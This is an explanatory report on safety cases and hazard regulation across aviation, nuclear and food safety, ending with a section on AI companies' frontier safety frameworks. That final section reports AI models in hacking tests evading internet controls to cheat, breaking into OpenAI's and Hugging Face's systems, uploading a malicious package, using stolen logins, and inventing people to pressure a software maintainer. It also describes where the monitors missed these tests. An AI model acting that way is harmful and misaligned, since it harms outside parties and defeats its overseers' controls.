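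Tim Kelly, whose research at the University of York had done much to establish how engineers structure safety arguments, published an article called "Are Safety Cases Working?" in January 2008, almost two years before the Nimrod Review. He described seven traps:

- The apologetic safety case: engineers write it after finishing the design and make excuses for the faults they find.
- The document-centric view: people think the aim is to produce a document.
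- The approximation to the truth: the argument leaves out the awkward details.
- The prescriptive safety case: the writer fills in a familiar structure or works through a standard clause by clause.
- Shelf-ware: nobody opens the safety case after the regulator accepts it.
- The imbalance of skills: the company has people who can write a safety case, but nobody has the skill to challenge it.
- The illusion of pictures: a large, colourful diagram makes a weak argument look convincing.

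Suppose that engineers finish designing a chemical reactor and then find that its pressure relief valve opens too slowly. A larger valve would mean redesigning the vessel, so the person writing the safety case argues that the delay is acceptable because the operators will notice the rising pressure and stop the feed. They might, but nobody would have chosen this arrangement at the start, and the writer is now looking for a reason to accept it. If work on the safety case had begun with the design, fitting a larger valve might have cost very little.

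Kelly's example of an approximation to the truth is a diagram containing the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", with the hazard log cited as evidence. In the Nimrod's case, hazard H73 was rated "Tolerable", and a reader would have had to find that entry in the log and question the rating to learn that the claim was false. The claim also covers only identified hazards, so it could be true even if the analysts had missed the worst one.

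A prescriptive safety case is the argument from compliance in a new format. Its author can go through a standard clause by clause, producing claims, arguments and evidence for each, without ever asking whether the standard covers the system's hazards.

### Leveson's objection

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose papers on the subject include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins groups her criticisms into confirmation bias, assurance after the fact, and paperwork. These problems reinforce one another. If the design is already complete, a serious fault will be expensive to fix, which adds to the safety case author's bias towards finding the system safe. And if nobody is going to change the design, the work can produce only a document.

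Leveson prefers that regulators require a specific process. In a 2014 post to a mailing list on system safety, she argued that following such a process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer does not select which information to give the regulator. A required process removes that choice, but bias can still enter wherever the process calls for judgement. Boeing's engineers had a set procedure for rating failures, and they still judged repeated activations of MCAS to be no worse than a single activation. The people who write the process can be biased too. The committee that drew the JSCE's map, not TEPCO's engineers, chose which earthquakes to leave off it.

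Defenders of safety cases have conceded a lot. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called most of Leveson's conclusions sensible, but thought that experienced practitioners already accepted them and that mature regimes such as Britain's had largely acted on them. Another contributor to the mailing list replied that stating the reasons for believing a system is safe helps people resist the bias that comes with any demonstration of safety, including one based on a standard. This seems right, since a reader can attack a stated reason more easily than an unstated one. But the same contributor admitted that the defence "that's not proper use of safety cases" gets weaker each time somebody has to use it.

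Both sides cite the Nimrod accident. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments instead of making the system safe. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them. The accident is good evidence that a safety case can be worthless, but it doesn't show whether the RAF would have been better off without one, because the fleet had flown with the same duct in the same bay for over 30 years before that safety case.

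Requiring a safety argument and requiring compliance with a standard are also less opposed than the debate suggests. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes the two approaches as fundamentally similar, since a standard also rests on an argument, though usually an unwritten one. However, standards change slowly and may not suit a particular system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to include elements of both approaches. The operator must show that the plant follows good engineering practice, and identify and justify any exceptions.

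### Do safety cases work?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the evidence for safety arguments and called it poor. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. They found many papers on how to draw, formalise and automate safety arguments, but very little research on whether the arguments make anything safer. They described reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes", and the main study of effectiveness relied on earlier publications and interviews in which practitioners described their own work.

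Several obstacles explain the gap in evidence. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, and no company will pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare two methods. Major accidents are also rare, and Wilkinson noted that it is hard to prove a safety case prevented one. That is a fair reply to demands for proof, but it could equally be used to defend a useless safety case.

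The York researchers would rather know whether a safety case regime does better than the alternatives, such as a highly prescriptive standard written for a single type of system, and where, when and how. They think "do safety cases work?" is the wrong question because writing one always has some effect, if only by using money that could have paid for something else, such as more testing.

They also want researchers to study how a safety case is supposed to help. For example, researchers often treat the amount of manual work as a weakness and try to automate it. But if the benefit comes from engineers having to understand their system well enough to explain it, software that writes the argument for them would remove that benefit and leave a better-looking document. Watching engineers at work could help show whether the benefit comes from the manual work, and would cost far less than a controlled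 trial.

### "Risk cases" and the new regulator

Besides the name "risk case", Haddon-Cave proposed that the document should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite (SHAPED). "Home-grown" meant that the armed forces or their regulator should write it, with a major role for the people who flew and repaired the aircraft.

On 16 December 2009 the Ministry of Defence (2009) announced what it called the most radical reform of its airworthiness procedures since military aviation began. Haddon-Cave welcomed the acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, a 2012 review by a panel of outside auditors, records the ministry's reasons for refusing the other four:

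| Refused recommendation | The ministry's reason |
|---|---|
| Rename safety cases "risk cases" | A new name would add confusion, and the ministry could achieve the same aim without it |
| Move the officials who authorise aircraft for service into the new regulator | The proposed arrangement was not agile enough and would weaken governance |
| Create a single professional body for safety experts | The ministry preferred to work with existing civilian bodies |
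| Rename the "Director General Change" the "Director General Stability", and a second post likewise | A title should describe the job, and improvement often requires change |

The figure of 80 out of 84 overstates how closely the reforms of safety cases followed Haddon-Cave's plan, because the ministry accepted some recommendations only "in principle". He wanted the regulator to own each risk case, but the ministry gave ownership to "duty holders", named people who are personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. That was arguably an improvement, because it follows Cullen's principle and because a regulator that owned a safety case would have to audit its own work. The ministry also still relied on manufacturers for the first version, which covers the design.

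The ministry did accept a new definition of the document as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", and the 2012 panel reported that the regulations included it. But the Military Aviation Authority's more recent manual defines a safety case as a compelling argument "that a system is safe". This definition still contains the presumption that Haddon-Cave had hoped to remove with the new name.

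The ministry established the Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010 under a senior officer and made it independent of the teams that bought and operated aircraft. The authority rewrote the regulations, introduced a common way of grading risks to life, trained its own auditors and took charge of accident inquiries. The 2012 panel found that people across military aviation understood and respected its independence, and that the regulations were shorter and easier to use, although the first batch had created a "bow wave" of work.

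On safety cases, the panel's review had some of the weakness that Haddon-Cave had criticised in audits. It marked the recommendation for a single, concise risk case as completed because the requirements were in the regulations. Elsewhere it said that it had not examined in detail whether anyone had shortened the safety cases. The panel had many recommendations to check and was open about this limit, but a reader who saw only the word "completed" could not tell whether the documents had changed.

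A second panel, in 2014, found the Authority effective and fit for purpose, according to the MAA External Audit Panel (2017). AIN's *Teething Troubles Beset New UK Military Air Safety Regime* (2014) reported that the new regime had contributed to delays for three new aircraft types: the Voyager tanker, the Watchkeeper drone and the Airseeker surveillance aircraft. Some managers in industry complained privately, and the Authority's leaders were unapologetic. The delays suggest the Authority was doing more than collecting signatures, though extra paperwork can also cause delays.

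The most direct evidence about safety cases comes from the Authority's own audits. Auditors found that people poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case, especially while the ministry was buying an aircraft and bringing it into service. All too often, the Authority wrote, a safety case was "simply a repository" for evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to a claim about safety. Work on safety cases also came late, so commanders often had to restrict what the finished aircraft could do. The Authority was created to prevent this problem, but its audits still found Kelly's apologetic safety cases several years after a national scandal.

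Wilkinson's view that mature British regimes had mostly dealt with the known problems was therefore too optimistic for military aviation. But these auditors had noticed that the arguments were missing, which Haddon-Cave's process audits would not have revealed. The Authority then commissioned research, which was reported in October 2016, and wrote its manual in response. The manual contains no template because people might fill one in "with minimal critical analysis".

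### Building doubt into the argument

Hawkins thinks better practice would help more than new notations or software. In his method, the writer challenges each part of the argument while writing it. His example is an insulin pump. The writer begins with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and defines "adequately safe" and "routine use". Next, the writer divides the claim by hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The writer must then look for reasons this first layer might be wrong and deal with them before adding another. Independent reviewers examine the finished argument, and someone updates it when the pump or its use changes.

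Hawkins keeps the main argument short by limiting it to claims about the system that bear directly on the causes of a hazard. Evidence about staff competence or test laboratory quality goes into separate "confidence arguments". This makes a weak claim about insulin doses, for example, easier to spot because it isn't mixed in with pages about training.

Assurance 2.0 goes further in recording doubts. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, developed it as a stricter version of the idea, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend it for AI systems too. In this approach, a specific reason to doubt part of the argument is called a defeater. It may attack a claim, the evidence for the claim, or the step from one to the other. The writer adds the defeater to the argument itself and has three ways to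 deal with it:

- show, with evidence, that the doubt is mistaken
- change the system or the claim so that the doubt no longer applies
- accept the doubt openly, and explain why the remaining risk is small enough

The claim doesn't count as established until the writer has done one of these. The aim is "indefeasible" assurance, meaning that people have searched thoroughly for doubts and none remains that would overturn the conclusion.

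In a short example based on the Nimrod's dry bay, the top claim would be that a fire in the bay is acceptably unlikely. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists four statements from the real safety case that supported such a claim, along with the facts that contradicted them. The doubts in the second column are new.

| Statement in the safety case | Defeater | What a check would have found |
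|---|---|---|
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Do the maintenance records agree? | About 30 leaks from couplings in 1988 alone |
| The duct is in use only while the engines start | Does anything use it in flight? | The cooling pack did, routinely |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | Is the insulation complete and in good condition? | Gaps, bare sections and poor condition in places |
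| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | Is there one in this bay? | No |

The first defeater needs only a little arithmetic. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks would take 30 million flying hours on average. To fly that many in a year, the RAF would have needed this many Nimrods in the air day and night:

30,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 3,400

If the safety case's figure was for each coupling rather than each aircraft, the discrepancy is smaller, but someone should still have had to explain it.

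Another defeater concerns the reasoning rather than the facts. Even if no coupling ever leaked, fuel from an overfilled tank could get into the bay from outside, as earlier flights had shown.

The team cannot show that any of these defeaters is mistaken, so the top claim fails. The team could then change how the RAF uses the aircraft, for example by banning use of the cooling pack in flight. The second statement would become true, but it would face a new defeater, which is that a crew might switch the pack on when the electronics overheat. A written instruction would be a weak answer, and disconnecting the pack would be a stronger one. The writer continues until the remaining doubts are small enough for a named person to accept.

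The example is easier than real work because everybody now knows where the fire started. A writer in 2004 would have had to raise doubts about hundreds of hazards without knowing which one mattered. Still, finding three of the four defeaters in the table required only looking at the aircraft or talking to the people who flew it.

Recording doubts doesn't protect anyone if people can ignore them. BAE Systems recorded its doubts about the Nimrod by leaving hazards "Open", and QinetiQ signed anyway. The rule is useful because an open defeater blocks the claim above it, but somebody has to enforce that. Listing defeaters can also become box-ticking. A writer under pressure can list ten easy doubts, answer them all and leave out the hard one. An outside reviewer who adds their own defeaters would make this harder, if they have the skills that Kelly found missing.

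Hawkins supports his method with a worked example, and Bloomfield and Rushby say they arrived at theirs through experience. Neither measures whether reviewers find more flaws with these methods. An experiment could measure this, and it would cost far less than assuring a real system twice. Researchers could plant the same faults in two versions of a safety case, one with recorded defeaters and one without, and randomly assign reviewers to a version, giving them equal time. Some of the planted faults should be hazards that the safety case never mentions. Otherwise the experiment would only test whether reviewers can criticise what is written, and not whether they notice dangerous omissions, like the missing earthquake off Fukushima.

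## Which rules keep operators looking for hazards?

A safety case is one way to make operators study their own hazards. Regulators have tried others, most of which target a particular weakness, such as an outdated assumption, a company that assesses its own work, or a checklist that people treat as complete.

### Technology, performance and management

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify rules by the stage of a company's work they govern. A technology rule, their name for a prescriptive rule, governs what the company does, for example by requiring a certain valve. A performance rule governs only the result, such as the amount of dust leaving a chimney. A management rule, such as a safety case requirement, governs planning. The company must look for its own hazards, write a plan to control them and usually keep records of how it carries out the plan.

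The best choice depends on how similar the companies are and how cheaply the regulator can measure the result:

| | Result is cheap to measure | Result is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Similar companies, stable technology | Technology or performance rule | Technology rule |
| Varied companies or changing technology | Performance rule | Management rule |

A technology rule suits handrails because open edges pose much the same danger on every building site. A performance rule suited Gujarat's chimneys because anyone with the right instrument could measure their emissions. But the American rule on hazardous chemical processes, which OSHA adopted in 1992, covers more than 25,000 sites, from the petroleum industry to public wastewater plants. No single device would make them all safe, and no laboratory test shows how safely a site handles its chemicals. OSHA therefore requires each site to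 analyse what could go wrong in its own processes.

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a Transportation Research Board study for the US pipeline regulator, found that people often call management rules "performance-based". Under these rules, the regulator checks whether the operator has a system for managing safety, but the label may lead people to think the regulator measures how safe a pipeline is.

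### When disasters are too rare to measure

Performance rules work badly against rare disasters. Imagine a law that allows each chemical plant an average of one major explosion in 10,000 years. A plant ten times as dangerous as this would still have a very good chance of running for 40 years without one:

(1 − 1/1,000)^40 ≈ 0.96

For a plant that just meets the limit, the chance is 99.6%. An inspector could not use the plants' records to tell the two apart, so nobody could enforce the limit before a disaster.

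A regulator can instead measure more frequent events, such as small leaks or near misses. The US offshore regulator has a confidential system for reporting near misses, and the reports may reveal what is most likely to cause a major accident. But the Transportation Research Board warns of a "streetlight effect", in which the regulator may set limits on whatever is easiest to count. Companies can also meet a target without reducing the danger, or invent the figures.

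Another option is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Liability needs no routine inspections, and it gives a company some reason to look for hazards that no regulator has listed. However, this incentive is weakest for the largest accidents, because managers may expect to have left before one happens, insurance or bankruptcy may reduce what the company pays, and some laws cap liability for nuclear accidents and oil spills.

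### Plans that nobody uses

Management rules directly require operators to look for hazards, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for accidents. After the Macondo blowout in 2010, critics blamed America's detailed offshore rules for a "compliance mind-set" among operators. The government kept those rules but also required each operator to identify the risks of its own operations and plan how to manage them. This approach can also lead operators to write long management-system documents that have little to do with the work, which some people in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping".

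Food safety shows how such a plan is supposed to work, and how it can fail. Since the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant has to:

1. identify the hazards at every stage of processing and assess how likely they are
2. find the points where it can remove or reduce them, such as a cooking step
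3. set a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature
4. check the limits at stated intervals and keep records
5. decide in advance what to do if a check fails.

The later steps depend on the first, because the plant won't set a limit for a hazard it has not identified. In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth. Coglianese and Lazer report that 44 had significant violations, and that 42 of these had an incomplete hazard analysis. Government inspectors already worked in the plants, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plan. Most knew too little about microbes to judge the plan itself. The 47 plants were less than 1% of the total and may not have been typical.

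Fish processors had even less supervision. The Food and Drug Administration inspected them once a year and looked at one product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major food bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These comparisons over time had no control group, so other changes may have helped. But an incomplete plan can still control the hazards it includes.

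Coglianese and Lazer also explain why a company might prefer not to look too hard. In their example, a company thinks a study has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to it. The study also has a 10% chance of finding a change that would benefit only the public and cost the company $2 million. If the company may ignore the expensive change, the study is worth on average:

0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

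If the regulator will make the company carry out whatever it finds, the value becomes:

0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

A company that has to fix the hazards it finds can be better off not looking for them. The regulator can make a hazard study compulsory, but the company can still keep it superficial or leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to notice. The duty to fix hazards can therefore weaken the search for them, unless somebody outside the company can tell whether the search was thorough.

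Massachusetts avoids this problem by requiring large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of their projects. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants to study the planning laws that 14 states adopted in the 1990s. Plants under these laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did.

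Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review, *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global*, puts the extra decline at 30% for certain kinds of pollution but reports that it tapered off after about six years. In interviews, Massachusetts managers said that the effect could wear off once they had made the easiest and cheapest changes. For quite a few of them, planning had become largely paperwork. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies deserve more use but are too unreliable to be the main tool for environmental protection.

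Requiring factories to plan but not to act would probably do less to prevent rare disasters than to reduce chemical waste. Wasting less of a chemical saves money every month, which gives managers a reason to carry out a good plan, but they may never know that they prevented an explosion.

### Assumptions that go out of date

A plan can be sound when the regulator approves it and wrong 20 years later. To address this, nuclear operators usually carry out a periodic safety review of the whole plant about every ten years. The IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft update of a 2013 guide, justifies this interval on the grounds that within ten years scientific knowledge and the plant's surroundings may change, equipment ages, and small modifications may add up to a danger. The review covers 14 topics, including the plant's design, ageing, hazard analysis and human factors.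 The operator compares the plant with current standards, not only those in force when it was built, and then considers the findings together. A similar review of the Nimrod might have recognised the combined danger of the hot duct and the refuelling equipment.

The timing of ten-year reviews would have mattered at Fukushima Daiichi. Unit 1 began commercial operation in 1971, so its third review would have been due in 2001, a year before the government's earthquake assessment. Unit 2 followed in 1974, so its third review would have been due in 2004, two years after the assessment. But the JSCE method was the accepted standard in 2004, so reviewers who only compared the plant with current standards would have found nothing wrong. To find the danger, they would have had to treat the government assessment as new information about the hazard. A ten-year cycle can also give people an excuse to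 leave a difficult question for the next review. The IAEA accepts other arrangements, such as dealing with each issue as it arises, if they achieve the same objectives.

A review helps only if somebody acts on the findings. Japan changed its law in 2012 so that existing reactors must meet new requirements. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2025), the new requirements came into force in July 2013, and a reactor must pass a review against them before it can restart. By the end of March 2025, companies had applied for reviews of 27 reactors, and 14 had returned to commercial operation.

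In November 2024 the Authority refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart, because nobody could rule out that a fault on the site was connected to a fracture zone under the reactor building. In 2002, by contrast, NISA had resolved uncertainty in the operator's favour when it let TEPCO leave out the earthquake off Fukushima.

The Authority has found it harder to hold companies to deadlines. Plants had five years from the approval of a reactor's construction plan to build facilities for dealing with terrorist attacks and similar emergencies. The Jakarta Post's *Japan nuclear plants threatened with closure over antiterrorism measures* (2019) reported that the Authority would order any reactor that missed the deadline to shut, and that all nine reactors then in operation were likely to miss it. Kyushu Electric had to stop one of its Sendai reactors for this reason in March 2020. But in April 2026 the Authority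 approved a plan to count the five years from when a reactor starts operating, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026). The old deadline may have been unrealistic, but under the new one a reactor could run for five years without the facility.

Periodic reviews and upgrades still depend on somebody choosing the right design basis. Stress tests, which the European Union began at its nuclear plants in 2011 after Fukushima, reduce this dependence. Engineers ordinarily check that a plant can withstand the wave in its design basis. In a stress test, they consider higher and higher waves until something important would fail, then work out what else would fail and how long the staff would have to respond. They also assume that the plant has lost power or cooling, whatever the cause.

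A "cliff edge" is engineers' term for a point where a slightly worse event does much more damage. Fukushima Daiichi had at least two. Water much above 6 metres would disable the seawater pumps. Water above 10 metres would reach the ground around Units 1 to 4 and could run into the basements. An engineer could have found both from a plan of the site, without predicting any earthquake. The next step would have been to estimate the cost of putting a generator and some batteries on higher ground.

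The European Commission concluded in 2012 that nearly all the plants tested needed improvements, so the tests did more than confirm existing licences. However, no plant can survive a wave of unlimited height, so someone has to decide which cliff edges are worth the cost of removing. Repeated tests may also become routine. If engineers always test the same flood, earthquake and power failure, operators will prepare for those and may neglect other hazards.

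### Companies that assess themselves

The operator usually does the periodic review and the stress test itself, so somebody else has to be able to challenge the results. HSE and Norway's offshore regulator employ large technical staffs that include experts in risk analysis. According to the Transportation Research Board, their specialists examine an operator's safety plans before work begins, and their inspectors visit offshore sites for extended periods. The US offshore regulator has trouble hiring such people and relies on outside audits, whose independence may depend on who pays the auditor.

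The argument for expert staff is strong, but it rests mostly on cases where they were missing, such as the meat inspections and NISA's failure to review TEPCO's calculations. The Board found that claims about the merits of different regulatory designs are too often anecdotal. Expert review can also become less critical over time, because specialists who have approved a plan may be reluctant to find fault with it later.

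After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress limited how much the FAA could leave to manufacturers. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, the FAA cannot delegate the review of a system safety assessment until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Boeing's four-second assumption might well have passed that check, since it came from the FAA's own guidance. The Act also requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, which might have helped more. Boeing would have had to consider whether to report its test pilot's slow response in the simulator.

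The Act also protects employees of aircraft manufacturers who report safety problems. This matters because most of the evidence about a hazard may be inside the company. Provan and Rae worked with one company whose field staff said they would "only ever report things that we can't hide". But employees who raise concerns need a response as well as protection from dismissal. The officials who disregarded the warning about the Nimrod fleet in 1998 did not need to punish the people who wrote it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion", which managers must formally consider. This procedure could still become a formality if managers replied politely but changed nothing.

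Rules can also make a named person responsible, to keep everyone from assuming that somebody else has checked. Britain's military duty holders must personally accept the risk to life from their aircraft. This gives them a reason to find out what that risk is, but also to collect documents that would protect them after an accident. The duty works better if the person can stop the flying or pay for a repair, because otherwise they can do little about an unacceptable risk except record it.

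### Checklists that look complete

Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, first published UL 4600 in 2020 as a standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case, but does not set a driving test for the vehicle to pass. It includes long lists of hazards, mistakes and unusual situations to consider. Some items are mandatory, while the developer may set others aside with a good reason. The developer must also look for hazards that the lists omit.

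The developer must also keep checking the safety case once the vehicle is on the road. For example, if the safety case assumes that the vehicle detects people on crutches as reliably as other pedestrians, the developer could track how often it detects them late. If this happened more often than the safety case allowed, the developer would have to revisit the argument, even if nobody had been hurt. This requirement addresses a problem with the Nimrod's safety case, whose figure for fuel leaks nobody compared with the maintenance records.

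UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, but a search for unlisted hazards is hard to assess because an assessor can see the hazards a developer added but not the ones it missed. As with defeaters, a developer in a hurry could treat the search as a longer checklist, adding a few easy hazards and then stopping. Surprises on the road may be a better guide. If vehicles keep meeting situations that nobody had considered, the search was probably too narrow.

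### Fixed rules or open-ended duties

A factory manager can find out before an inspection whether the exits comply with a fixed rule, and two inspectors will usually agree. Open-ended duties are harder to judge. Massachusetts requires companies to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, and inspectors may disagree about what that means. Coglianese and Lazer add that vague rules make it easier for an inspector to favour the company.

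When a regulator adds detail to a general duty, the duty becomes more like a checklist. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that operating procedures must cover, including start-up and emergency shutdown. The list is easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate procedures", but a company may cover those eight subjects and look no further. Some regulators keep the binding rule general and put the detail in optional guidance. Companies may then treat the guidance as compulsory, because following it is the surest way to get approval.

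The US pipeline regulator has been adding detail to its management rules because of worries that they were ambiguous and that some operators were performing poorly. HSE and its Norwegian counterpart have kept theirs general because they fear that too much direction would make operators feel less responsible for safety. Both choices may be reasonable, since the British and Norwegian regulators have more specialists to judge an unusual plan.

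Open-ended duties also cost more and require more skill, so small firms can struggle with them. The Transportation Research Board cites a study of American chemical risk plans in which some smaller firms stored chemicals off-site to stay below the regulatory threshold. Some of those chemicals were kept in unsafe conditions, so avoiding the duty to analyse the hazard had made it worse.

Regulators can use more than one kind of rule. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, requires hazard plans and also sets limits for salmonella and *E. coli*. Laboratory tests can reveal that a plan isn't working, and the plan covers the meat that nobody tests. For a known hazard with a proven remedy, such as a locked fire exit, a fixed rule is usually enough. A duty to search is more useful where hazards differ between sites or change over time, but only if the regulator can recognise a poor search.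 A government that can't pay for that expertise may prevent more accidents with a fixed rule it can enforce.

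## Do AI companies' safety frameworks invite box-ticking?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have largely written their own rules. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from these models. Each company can change the framework it has to follow, and outsiders see only part of how the company applies it.

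### From a risk to a release decision

The vocabulary varies, but a typical framework takes a company through five steps:

1. Choose the severe risks to watch, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that greatly speeds up AI research.
2. Set a capability threshold for each risk, the level of ability at which a model would need extra protection.
3. Test whether the model has reached it.
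4. If it has, add safeguards, such as filters against dangerous requests and security against theft of the model.
5. Decide whether to release the model, delay it or stop developing it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the hacking ability of its model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 22 September OpenAI had released Astra, and OpenAI (2026) called it the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Crossing the threshold made the release depend on safeguards rather than ruling it out, so it matters a great deal who judges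 whether the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now uses a looser design. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, with rules for external review. The policy still has capability thresholds, and Anthropic revised the one for chemical and biological weapons in May 2026.

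### Promises that changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that it matched each level of capability with required protections, and that Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. Semafor quoted one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

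In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Any company can do that, whereas the old commitment was valuable because it took away the option not to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

There is a reasonable case for the change. If one careful company stops, less careful ones may take the lead. A rule that requires a company to stop at a threshold is also less useful when nobody can tell whether the threshold has been crossed. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published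 a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

OpenAI is rewriting its framework too, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Requirements sometimes need revising, as TEPCO's licence shows, since it kept the same tsunami height for 45 years. But a company that can rewrite a requirement can always make itself compliant. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its own record and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The new version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

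The same review found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. This matters more than a test being three days late, because a dangerous model can score below the threshold on a weak test. Lateness is also much easier to notice. Anthropic judged that neither lapse had created more than minimal risk. It does publish its lapses and a marked-up copy of most revisions, so outsiders can see what it has changed.

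### Grading twelve documents

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best mark any company earned on each criterion.

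| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what safeguards the company will use | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: how it finds risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk it will accept, and how it measures risk | 17% | 39% |

The 54% ceiling is good evidence that companies could promise more, because at least one of them has already made each promise. But a company could reach it by copying its competitors' paragraphs, without running one new test, so the score would be no evidence of how safe the company is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded the presence of commitments, not their quality, and that documented commitments may not reflect practice. Some of the grades are also out of date, since Anthropic has replaced the version that scored 34%.

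A low grade matters in practice because if a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, nobody can show that the company broke it. Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most of the frameworks, and it was often unclear who had the final decision. They concluded that the frameworks currently work better as planning tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

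The frameworks' shared gaps are more revealing than the ranking. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. For the risk that people lose control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

### The argument from the framework

Axios also reported that, in August 2026, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. That may be right, and the length of the report proves nothing either way. But a reader who takes such a statement as proof of safety is relying on a version of the argument from compliance:

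- The framework covers every severe hazard of this model, and its safeguards keep each of them acceptably small.
- The assumptions behind its thresholds and tests still hold.
- The records of tests and safeguards match what people and models did.
- Therefore the model is acceptable.

The claim to cover every hazard is the weakest. Bridge designers had seen ships hit bridges for decades before AASHTO published its method, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do after they train it. As Lee and colleagues point out, a model's behaviour can also change with prompting, further training or size, so a complete list of hazards may become incomplete within months. Most frameworks nevertheless start from a fixed list of risk areas. In the summer of 2026, a hazard appeared that the companies' precautions did not cover.

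### Tests that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking hacking tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were largely trying to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that the models discussed with one another.

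The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it eventually found four incidents. An outside company had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

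On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed odd traffic leaving its systems. It had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, the model proposed malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

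Each organisation later described what it had been watching and what it had missed:

| Organisation | Precautions it had | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitors on many major training runs and most internal coding agents | The monitors did not run on these tests |
| Anthropic | Audits before release, and monitoring of its internal coding agents | Third-party tests above all, and any exercise with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution |
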